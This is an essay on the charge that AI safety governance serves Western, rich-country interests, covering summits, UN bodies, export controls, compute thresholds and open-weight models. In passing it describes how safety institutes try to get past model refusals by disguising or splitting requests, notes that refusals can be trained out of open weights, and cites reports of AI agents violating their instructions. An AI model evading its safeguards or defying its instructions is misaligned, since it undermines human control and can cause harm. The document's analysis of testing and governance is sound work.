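# The objection that AI safety governance serves a Western, rich-country agenda

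## Background: who makes AI safety rules, and who the Global South is

AI safety governance consists of the laws, standards, institutes, summits and agreements that aim to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It took its present international form at a summit in Britain in November 2023. Most of its working institutions are in rich countries, and the companies whose models it concerns are mostly American or Chinese. Officials, scholars and civil society groups in developing countries object that the agenda reflects the priorities of those few states and companies and serves everyone else poorly.

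Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering medical questions and translating a contract. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which governments endorsed at that first summit, defines the frontier as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced systems of the day. The frontier therefore moves as models improve, and a model that was part of it in 2023 is unremarkable in 2026. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large harm, such as an engineered pandemic, a vast cyberattack or loss of human control over AI. The governments at Bletchley warned of potential "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

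Very few countries can build the most advanced AI models, because training them takes enormous computing power. A United Nations (UN) panel of scientists estimates that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves about a tenth for all other countries (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing for the Brookings Institution in Washington).

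The rules that apply to this small group of builders are mostly voluntary. The European Union (EU) has a binding AI Act, but it has delayed the Act's duties for high-risk uses by 16 months. Under an executive order that President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, American developers may give their government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release, but they don't need a licence. The summit declarations are not binding.

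### What a safety institute does

A safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models, ideally before their release. The developer gives the institute's staff access to the model, sometimes with its usual refusals switched off so that the staff can see what it is able to do. They give it tasks in the areas that worry them, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw or correcting a faulty laboratory protocol of the kind needed to grow a pathogen. They compare the results with those of earlier models and human specialists. With the refusals on, they also try to get around them by disguising a forbidden request or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. The institute reports its findings to the developer, which in most countries decides alone what to change before launch.

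The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Tanner and colleagues list its agreements to test models before release, with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from May 2026.

Tests of this kind measure model risk, the harm that a model's capabilities could cause. Deployment risk is the harm that comes from how and where people use a model, and researchers in a laboratory in London or Washington see little of it. A model may show no dangerous skill with weapons and still give bad advice to a patient who writes in Hausa, or lead a welfare office to remove an eligible family from its rolls. Much of the disagreement between supporters of the institutes and their critics in developing countries is about how to divide money and attention between the two risks.

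### Who the Global South is

"Global South" is a loose political name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. It does not strictly follow geography, since it includes Mongolia, in the Northern Hemisphere, but not Australia, in the Southern. Some authors say "Global Majority" instead because most of the world's people live in these countries. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) applies that term to India.

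What these countries share is a long experience of living under rules that others wrote. Their interests in AI differ widely.

Countries in the Global South have different interests in AI, so anyone who claims to speak for all of them is likely to be speaking for only some. India has a large software industry and wants to make AI as well as use it. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that the country's electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. In the same week, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance that aims to secure semiconductor supply chains and counter Chinese AI efforts. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are richer per person than several EU members and have the capital and energy to run large data centres. Nigeria has more than 200 million people,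 many of them without reliable electricity, and needs models that work in its languages. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and will not train a frontier model under any plausible policy. It has more reason to care about the price and terms on which it can buy AI, and about whether its banks and hospitals could withstand an AI-assisted attack. A limit on the sale of advanced chips would disrupt Saudi and Indian plans but have little effect on Barbados.

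China is hard to classify. It calls itself a developing country and seeks the support of other developing countries. In July 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai. Yet China builds frontier models and holds more computing power than any country except the United States, which puts it among the makers in the divide critics describe between those who make the technology and those who live with it.

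### The summits, from Bletchley Park to Geneva

The summit series began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1–2 November 2023, a closed event of about 100 participants. Twenty-eight countries and the EU took part and endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the founding text of the series. They included Global South countries such as Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In the declaration, the governments listed bias, privacy, fairness and data protection among the issues they considered critically important, and they welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. But its working agenda covered only frontier risk, with plans to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers and to develop national policies to address them.

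The second meeting, on 21–22 May 2024, was called the AI Seoul Summit. Its title dropped the word "safety", and its agenda covered innovation and inclusivity as well as safety. The group of leaders was also smaller. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, while 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) lists the ten as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The ten did not include India or any African or Latin American country. The same leaders also signed an annex on cooperation in the science of AI safety.

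France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. It drew over 1,000 participants, and discussion shifted towards investment and national industry. The US vice-president, JD Vance, spoke of "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States did not sign the closing statement (Brookings, *Sovereignty, safety, and scale*, 2026).

India held the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, and named it the AI Impact Summit. It was the first in the series to take place in the Global South and the first that people could attend without an invitation. Brookings puts attendance at 300,000, while Alanoca and Okolo put it at 600,000. Alanoca and Okolo also write that the organisers left civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the heads of the large technology companies appeared.

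The New Delhi Declaration rests on seven pillars:

- development of human capital
- access for social empowerment
- trustworthiness of AI systems
- energy efficiency
- use of AI in science
- "democratizing AI resources", which means cheaper and wider access to computing power and other basic inputs
- economic growth and social good

Under most of these headings the endorsers took note of some voluntary scheme. These include a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, meant to widen access to basic AI resources and support local innovation, and a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country may adapt. In a short passage on secure and robust AI, the endorsers also spoke well of "industry-led voluntary measures". The words "frontier", "catastrophic", "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the text. Their absence may not show that one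 concern has really displaced another, since declarations of this sort are easy to make and their wording follows the host's priorities.

Alongside the declaration, frontier companies voluntarily committed to publish anonymised figures on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in languages and cultures that current tests neglect. The second commitment concerns deployment risks that standard laboratory tests miss. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that works on catastrophic risk, complained to Nolan that people had urgently discussed loss of control and threats to national security in the corridors, but that none of it reached the official outcome.

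Published counts of the declaration's endorsers range from 86 to 92, largely because more governments joined after the summit closed. The Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations when the meeting ended, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported 91 endorsers by 24 February. A later official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries: 90 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list includes the United States, China, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Oman, but not Nigeria, South Africa, Pakistan or Barbados. Only 12 of Africa's 54 states are on it. Absence from the list need not mean a refusal, but fewer than half of the UN's members endorsed the declaration, even though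 India designed the summit around development.

Switzerland will hold the fifth summit in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) sets out two priorities: prosperity and progress for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The word "safe" thus reappears, in the second priority. The summit's name includes no theme, and ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that the Swiss chose it for inclusivity and neutrality. Swissinfo (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates will follow as host in 2028.

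### Standing bodies and the United Nations

Governments agreed at the Seoul summit to set up a network of safety institutes, which does the technical work between summits. Its members share what they learn about models' capabilities and limitations and, in the words of the UK government, monitor "AI harms and safety incidents". The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only African country. In December 2025 the members renamed the network from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

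The UN has two newer bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions and issued its first report in July 2026. Its co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, deliberately made no policy recommendations. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all 193 member states, first met in Geneva the same month.

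AI has gone from a rare topic to a common one in the UN General Assembly's general debate, where national leaders speak each September. Four years ago, five delegations raised it. In September 2026, 128 of 194 did, according to a count that the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, gave at the close of the debate (Global Issues, *The Takeaway Day 6*, 2026). Rahman also said that AI had come up more often than climate change, but that is doubtful. *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (Anews, 2026) reports that his own spokesperson said a day later that nearly three-quarters of speakers had raised climate, against a preliminary figure of more than 60% for AI.

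The leaders who mentioned AI wanted different things. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of companies of running a race without ethical limits and bypassing the UN, and called for regulation of both big technology firms and AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, was more worried that the gains would go to a few. Trump said the United States would encourage the technology and rejected any scheme for global control. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to create the conditions for "responsible pacing", according to the Cyprus Mail's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026). Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of frontier AI so that safeguards can keep up.

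On 23 September, while the debate was still running, France convened the Security Council on the same subject. The Council had discussed AI since 2023, but *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes this meeting as the Council's first devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. The Council has only 15 member states, and none of the five with permanent seats and vetoes is African or Latin American.

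### The three versions of the objection

The development objection is that the focus on catastrophe crowds out attention to development and to the harms AI is already doing. The access objection is that safety rules let those who already have advanced AI keep it from others. The consent objection is that rules about a risk to everyone lack legitimacy when most of the affected countries had no part in making them.

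## The development objection: catastrophic risk takes attention from poverty and present harms

People usually make the development objection in a speech or an opinion essay, where they rarely set out its steps. Written out, it runs like this:

1. The attention, money and diplomatic time that the world gives to governing AI are limited, so whatever goes to one problem is lost to another.
2. Catastrophic risk takes a large share of them.
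3. The claims of poor countries, for development and for protection from harms that AI is already doing, are more urgent than catastrophic risk, or more certain.
4. More urgent or more certain claims should come first.
5. The focus on catastrophe therefore works against poor countries.

It is a question of fact whether attention is scarce in this way, how much of it goes to catastrophic risk, and how certain present harms are. Urgency is partly a moral question, because it depends on how much extra weight one gives to people who are already badly off. The rule that urgent or certain claims should come first is entirely moral. People who make the objection tend to leave this rule unstated, although their conclusion doesn't follow without it.

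*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a similar argument, the Distraction Argument, from articles, blog posts and interviews. Critics who make this argument say that talk of human extinction feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. Together, they say, these effects distract governments from the harm AI does today. The Distraction Argument doesn't include poverty. The development objection is broader because its supporters think a lack of electricity, computing power or trained staff also deserves that attention.

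### What its holders say

The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, told delegates in Geneva in July 2026 that AI is "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* argued that most of these countries lack the means to build, govern or benefit from AI, and that they risk becoming more dependent on foreign systems, including some that companies have trained on their national data.

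The Centre made seven requests. It wants developing countries to control how their data is used for training, to get finance for infrastructure (partly through a proposed Global Fund on AI) and to form more partnerships for building capacity. It also wants mandatory technology transfer, support for open-source AI, and national rules that are compatible without being uniform. The seventh request, the only one that mentions safety, is for a real part in setting "AI standards, safety approaches and evaluation frameworks". The Centre said nothing about catastrophic risk.

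African leaders have put the point more sharply. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) quotes Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed: "Our slumber worries me more than AI." It also cites Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian businessman, who said in 2025 that Africa should not even talk about AI while it lacks ordinary electricity. Elumelu's position goes further than the development objection, since it would rule out AI for farmers as well as AI safety.

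Speaking for President Bola Tinubu, Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, told the UN General Assembly on 24 September 2026, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) describes this as a rejection of a risk-first approach. Shettima went on to compare AI with a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's, and said that much of the anxiety about AI reflects distrust among those present (allAfrica, *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)*, 2026).

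The comparison works for misuse, where someone intends the harm, but less well for loss of control, because a knife cannot act against the person holding it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that evidence of AI agents violating their instructions is accumulating.

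Nigeria's position is broader than the "paranoia" line. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, Shettima delivered another message from Tinubu, which Nairametrics (2025) reported as a warning that AI must not deepen inequality. According to News Central's *Tinubu Urges G20 to Adopt Global Ethical Standards for AI* (2025), Nigeria also supported global principles "rooted in safety, transparency and equity".

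Scholars have made the objection at greater length. In February 2025 the Brookings Institution began a series of commentaries on AI safety from the Global Majority, under the computer scientist Chinasa Okolo. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, argued that the prevailing idea of AI safety mainly serves technology institutions and high-income countries. In her view, discussion had "disproportionately focused on speculative existential risks" and played down harms that societies already suffer. (An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival.)

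Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), the transcript of a launch event where her contributors spoke, shows how much they differed. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, who spoke for Oceania, was the most hostile to the existing field. He called it a "technological theology" and said, "We say AI safety is about controlling present damage." His examples were the water and power that data centres consume in a region where the sea is rising. Craig Ramlal, from the University of the West Indies, wanted a wider definition of safety that included control over local data, the loss of call-centre and tourism jobs, and the effect of power cuts and storms on AI systems. Maia Levy Daniel said Spanish has no perfect translation for "AI safety".

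Jam Kraprayoon took frontier risk seriously. He expected advanced models to make criminals better at cyberattacks, and pointed to the scam centres of Myanmar and Cambodia, where hundreds of thousands of people already work. He wanted the United States, Britain and the EU to include Southeast Asian expertise in their tests of frontier models. He was asking for the region to have a larger role in the frontier agenda, which doesn't fit the claim that the agenda is a distraction.

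### A model that passes its tests and still does harm

Liz Orembo (2026) makes the objection more precise in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*. Orembo works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy. She argues that most international safety work measures model risk, while many of the harms Africans experience are deployment risks. One of her examples is a credit-scoring system that quietly shuts informal workers out of finance. The invented details below show how that can happen.

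A lender in Nairobi buys access to a foreign general-purpose model that passed every test a safety institute gave it before release. The lender gives the model each loan applicant's payslips, tax records and bank statements and asks how likely the person is to repay. A woman who has sold vegetables at the same market for fifteen years applies for money to buy a refrigerator. She earns a steady cash income but has no payslips. The model treats the missing records as a sign of risk and gives her a low score, so the lender's software rejects her application.

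The trader gets a text message that gives no reason for the refusal. The branch staff can't override the score, and she doesn't know of any office that would hear a complaint. Thousands of other traders receive the same message, but nobody collects the refusals, so the pattern goes unnoticed. Nothing the model has done would count as dangerous in a frontier test. If a government used similar software to decide who gets a welfare payment, a wrong refusal could leave a family without food.

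Orembo also argues that the instruments of safety governance, such as risk categories, transparency reports and voluntary commitments, depend on working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, formal jobs that leave records, and a press and civil society able to expose failures. Suppose the model's developer publishes a report admitting that the model is less accurate for people with few financial records. In a country with those institutions, a journalist may read the report, a regulator may open an inquiry and a court may order compensation. The institutions, in her words, "convert disclosure into consequences". Where they are weak or missing, the lender can carry on as before, even though the developer has kept its promise to disclose.

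This is a strong argument against treating a passed frontier test as proof that a product is safe to use, but a weaker one against the institutes that run the tests, because an institute in London has no authority over a lender in Nairobi. Kenya's parliament could give loan applicants a right to an explanation and an appeal without an international agreement.

The line between model risk and deployment risk is also less clear than the credit case suggests. Orembo counts language failures as deployment risks and cites a UN scientific panel's finding that machine translation had rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides". But a laboratory anywhere could find that fault before release by testing the right languages. Much of what critics call deployment risk may be model risk that nobody has tested for.

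### Regulation first or growth first

Civil society groups and governments both make the development objection, but they tend to want different things from a regulator. Many civil society groups put present harms first and want governments to restrain companies now, while many governments put growth and adoption first and often want fewer restraints.

*AI regulation talk* (2026), a Bot Populi essay published ahead of the Geneva dialogue, belongs to the civil society side. It objects that by the Seoul summit governments had narrowed safety to malicious uses, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, and to thresholds for severe risks. It calls for more regulation through a binding global agreement, a precautionary approach to new AI, and "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate diplomacy under which powerful states carry more of the burden. It also criticises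 India for avoiding a comprehensive law and leaving industry to voluntary standards.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, told the General Assembly nearly the opposite. Jahangir and Hendrix quote his commitment to "not regulate preemptively", along with limited liability for companies operating with AI agents, and tax incentives. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, asserted each nation's right to develop its own models and deployment strategies in line with its own goals. His position is milder, since a country could use that right to regulate strictly.

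Iluobe and Selvan offer some evidence that the growth-first view is common in Africa. They read the AI strategies of 13 countries and the African Union and rated the emphasis on development as high in all of them. They rated attention to safety as low in six countries (Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia) and high in Morocco and Nigeria. Nigeria's strategy includes a formal framework for assessing risk, which is again hard to reconcile with the talk of paranoia. Iluobe and Selvan coded the documents by hand, and such strategies often promise more than a government can carry out, so the ratings are only a rough guide to governments' priorities and poor evidence of what they do in practice.

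In the credit case, the two groups would disagree. A digital rights group would ask the government to make the lender explain each refusal and let applicants appeal to a person. A growth-minded minister might answer that the rule would make small loans more expensive or drive the lender away. The minister could dismiss both this demand and a London laboratory's warning about pathogens as concerns for rich countries.

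On regulation, then, civil society groups in the Global South have more in common with campaigners against catastrophic risk than with many of their own governments, because the groups and the campaigners both want binding duties on developers. Governments that put growth first are closer to Washington's position. Brazil's President Lula is one exception. According to Global Times, he called a failure to regulate an "unforgivable historical omission".

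### Which resources are really shared

The argument assumes that attention and money given to catastrophic risk are lost to development. For money, this is often doubtful. If Britain closed its safety institute, the savings would probably not go to power lines in Zambia. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, answer the Distraction Argument partly by saying that attention and resources "are not always zero-sum". They concede that some trade-offs exist. For instance, cleaning bias and abuse out of training data makes sense as a remedy for present harms, but people worried about extinction may think it useless. Their examples come mostly from American and British politics, which limits what they can show about a foreign ministry with two officials for all digital policy. Experiments and studies of documents can help to answer the separate question of whether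 concern about catastrophe has displaced other concerns.

Diplomatic time is scarcer. Danish, a South Centre programme officer who writes under a single name, complains in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (2026) that there are too many forums with overlapping agendas and competing approaches, and that these have in some cases pushed developing countries' priorities aside. A small delegation can't attend them all. But the complaint is about the number of meetings, several of which are about development, and cutting frontier risk from the agenda in Geneva would not reduce that number.

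A development agenda can also fail for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. In *From Davos to New Delhi, Rupture of Global Order Tests AI Governance*, Gillwald (2026) reports that when South Africa led the G20 in 2025 and tried to put equality and sustainability at the centre of its work on AI, the planned ministerial declarations were reduced to weaker chair's statements. She blames American obstruction, the positions of other Western democracies and the influence of multilateral agencies. She doesn't suggest that fear of runaway AI crowded out South Africa's proposals.

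### Whether urgency implies priority

A problem is urgent if it needs action soon. Whether it deserves the most effort also depends on how large and how likely the harm is, and how much difference the effort would make.

A country's money can sometimes do more good when spent on the problem with the smaller expected harm. Suppose a faulty benefits system will certainly harm 10,000 people this year, while an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of harming 10 million. The expected toll of the catastrophe, its probability multiplied by its size, is 100,000 people, ten times as many. Now suppose a small country has money for one project. It could halve the harm from the benefits system, sparing 5,000 people, or lower the risk of catastrophe by a thousandth of its present level, sparing 100 people in expectation, so it should fix the benefits system. With the same money, a country that is home to frontier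 developers might lower the risk by a tenth, sparing 10,000 people in expectation, so it should work on preventing the catastrophe.

These sums would come out differently for someone who gives extra weight to the poorest people or distrusts guesses about small probabilities. Still, they suggest that the development objection is a stronger reason for a poor country such as Zambia to spend little on frontier testing than for the United States to do so. A poor country may be right both to spend almost nothing of its own on this testing and to hope that the United States spends a great deal.

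Iluobe and Selvan consider a related defence of growth-first governments, that AI safety is a luxury good to be pursued once basic needs are met. They accept that this has some merit, but reply that the most important risks for Africa are already present in disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses, and that dependence on foreign technology is growing now. They also argue that the supposed trade-off between safety and opportunity is partly a product of politics, since large technology firms help decide which problems count as priorities. The first reply is convincing about surveillance and mostly supports civil society groups against growth-first ministers, but it does little to support action against engineered pandemics or loss of control.

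Certainty is also a poor guide to priorities when a harm may be irreversible. The United Nations panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it. A government that waits until catastrophic risk is as well documented as biased lending will act too late to prevent the first catastrophe.

Nigeria accepts this kind of reasoning on climate change. According to allAfrica, Shettima rejected "the false choice between development and climate action" in the same address that contains the "paranoia" line. He also restated a goal of net-zero emissions by 2060, although Africa produces less than 4% of greenhouse gases. The cases differ because the evidence on climate is far stronger and Africans already live with the damage. Nigeria also attached conditions, including finance and technology transfer. Even so, a government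 that puts development first can treat a long-term global danger as its own concern when the terms are fair.

### The risk itself, or its share of attention

Some people who raise this objection doubt that catastrophic risk is real enough to govern. Kereopa-Yorke charges the field with "chasing undefined futures", and the Nigerian remark about paranoia seems to express the same doubt. This version of the objection depends on the evidence, which has moved against it since Okolo wrote of "speculative" risks in early 2025. If AI agents already violate their instructions, "speculative" no longer describes all of the danger, though its scale and timing remain open to dispute.

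Others accept the risk and object only to how much of the agenda it takes up. Orembo calls worries about deception, weapons and loss of control "legitimate concerns" that "deserve serious attention". She already accepts that frontier risk is real, so more evidence of it doesn't answer her objection. Her objection would fail only if the present division of effort were reasonable, but people who raise it seldom say what a reasonable division would be.

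Some of what critics want can be done without taking attention from catastrophic risk. A safety institute that starts testing models in Hausa and Swahili will need more staff, but it doesn't have to stop testing whether models can help make a pathogen. A two-day summit of ministers, however, has a fixed amount of time, so an hour on loss of control leaves an hour less for electricity.

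## The access objection: safety rules keep technology out of reach

Some governments accept that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe but distrust the proposed remedies. They fear that the countries and companies that already have the technology will use safety to justify conditions that latecomers cannot meet. Everyone else would then have to rent AI on terms set by the leaders.

Pakistan made this argument at the Security Council's meeting of 23 September 2026, while acknowledging the danger of AI. According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), its deputy prime minister and foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said the first priority was to keep human judgement and control at every stage of AI's development, including control over how fast its capabilities grow. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026)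 reports that he also welcomed the recognition that competition is driving a race no one can win safely.

Dar said that Pakistan took calls for pacing seriously but that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping", as quoted by Jahangir and Hendrix. He argued that if a few set the pace while restrictions held others back, existing divides would widen and a safety agenda could become a strategy of exclusion. A year earlier, in September 2025, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, had voiced a similar worry. He told the Council that AI must not become a tool of "technological monopoly", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*.

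Whether pacing is gatekeeping depends on whom it binds. If the leading developers agree to stop at their present level of capability for two years, a laboratory in Karachi that is three years behind can use the time to close most of the gap, though Pakistan may have to wait longer for better products from abroad. Dar's warning applies to an agreement that also bars anyone else from reaching that level without permission from the leaders' governments. The leaders would keep what they have, and the laboratory would have to ask its competitors' governments to let it catch up.

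No pacing agreement exists yet, so the objection rests on other restrictions, some in force and some proposed. They differ a good deal in whom they hold back, and only some have safety as their stated purpose.

### Chip export controls

The most direct barrier is US export controls on advanced AI chips. American companies design most of these chips, and the US government claims authority over where they go, even when they are made in Taiwan.

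The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, tightened the control with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers already needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists five additions: Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. BIS chose them because it sees a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Pakistan was already in one of the older country groups because of American concern about missile technology.

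*Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Katten, explains that the rule for the five new countries exempts recipients headquartered in the United States, on condition of monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Jakarta without a licence, while an Indonesian company's supplier needs one. The computing power would be in Indonesia, but an American company would decide who uses it and at what price. Of the restrictions now in force, this one comes closest to what Dar described.

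BIS also wants to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they cannot import. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give a company from a restricted country more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how fast chips calculate. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. BIS will judge applications case by case.

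China is the main target, but the restricted list consists of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including Haiti, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Few Congolese companies will want 750 chips soon, but one that did would face the same limit as a Chinese competitor, for reasons unrelated to AI. At the same Security Council meeting, the Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to developing countries becoming "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*.

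The stated purpose of these controls is rivalry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), cites national security and the need to close a loophole in existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) It mentions neither pandemics nor loss of control. The US government has also been the firmest opponent of international safety rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that it should not be "establishing a global regulatory scheme", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. AI safety governance is hard to blame for chip controls imposed by a government so hostile to it.

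Safety and rivalry have been hard to separate in American policy. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that the US government came to treat computing power as a measure of danger without defining the harm it wanted to prevent. Officials could then change the rules as their commercial interests changed. In December 2025, for example, the Trump administration approved sales of H200-class chips to selected customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. Those sales are hard to explain if the aim was to keep dangerous technology from a rival.

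This history gives latecomers reason to worry about pacing as well. Governments that slowed their own companies would want to stop others from overtaking them, and chip licensing is the obvious tool. Officials could use the same licences to enforce a fair agreement or to protect American sales.

### Computing-power thresholds

A computing-power threshold is the amount of training computation above which a developer takes on extra duties, such as testing and reporting. The United States and the EU have both set one, with safety as the stated purpose. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order set the US threshold at 10²⁶ operations, citing the danger of weapons and cyberattacks. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

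Gupta and Reddie say that thresholds of this kind hinder local innovation in the Global South and make its companies depend on services from the North, a result they call "enforced technological underdevelopment". The phrase may describe the effect of export controls, but the numbers don't support applying it to safety thresholds.

An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40% of that. A company with 750 of these chips would need about a year of continuous training to reach the European threshold and more than ten years to reach Biden's. At $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. Only a handful of developers spend that much on one model, and almost none of them are in developing countries other than China. A Nigerian start-up that adapts an existing model to Hausa will use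 a tiny fraction of that computation. Chip controls can stop it from getting hardware long before a safety threshold imposes any duty on it.

This reply could become weaker over time. If the cost of computing halves every two years, the $140 million run will cost about $9 million after eight years. A threshold that nobody updates would then apply to universities and middle-sized companies in many countries.

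Gupta and Reddie are more persuasive when they argue that computing thresholds miss dangerous systems. They report that the Ukrainian military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on modest hardware. They would judge AI by what it can do and how people use it, with regularly updated tests of dangerous capabilities. This might be better for safety, but it would also bring more developers under scrutiny, so latecomers who want as few rules as possible should prefer the cruder computing threshold. For example, a small biology model from a university in Pretoria would fall far below the threshold but might well show dangerous capabilities when tested.

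Yoshua Bengio, the co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, asked the Security Council for a stronger measure, the licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Developers would then need permission instead of only having to test their models. This would make no difference to most poor countries. But India and Saudi Arabia might one day be able to pay for a frontier model, and they would have good reason to ask who grants the licences and whether those already in the lead need them too.

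### Limits on open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, called weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. Such models matter a great deal to countries that cannot build their own. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patients' records abroad. Local engineers can adapt the model to a language that foreign companies neglect, and the developer cannot switch it off during a trade dispute.

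The safety argument for limiting open-weight models is that nobody can recall weights after publication, and a user with modest skills can train away a model's refusals. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, publishing its weights would make that help permanently available to everyone. But companies also make money by selling access to closed models, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether safety or profit led to a particular decision.

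This barrier is still mostly hypothetical in law. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put an export control on the weights of some advanced closed models, but no one enforced it. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November rule removed that control along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule.

An American limit on open release would also achieve little on its own. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says many countries face a choice between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. An effective limit would need China's agreement and would take away the option that gives poorer countries the most independence.

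Defenders of the present arrangement reply that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. That is good enough for most purposes, and a ministry that wants to translate health leaflets loses little by using a model that is a few months behind. But this depends on the ministry being able to get chips to run the model, and on a small number of companies, many of them Chinese, continuing to release their models. A short lag would also be a problem for safety, because dangerous capabilities would reach everyone as quickly as useful ones unless developers held some models back.

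### Compliance costs

A rule that applies equally to everyone can still burden smaller organizations more. If a safety audit costs $500,000, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.005% of its revenue on it, while a start-up in Nairobi with revenue of $2 million would spend a quarter. Gupta and Reddie make the same point about reporting duties, secure facilities and dealings with outside evaluators, which smaller laboratories often cannot afford even though large companies can.

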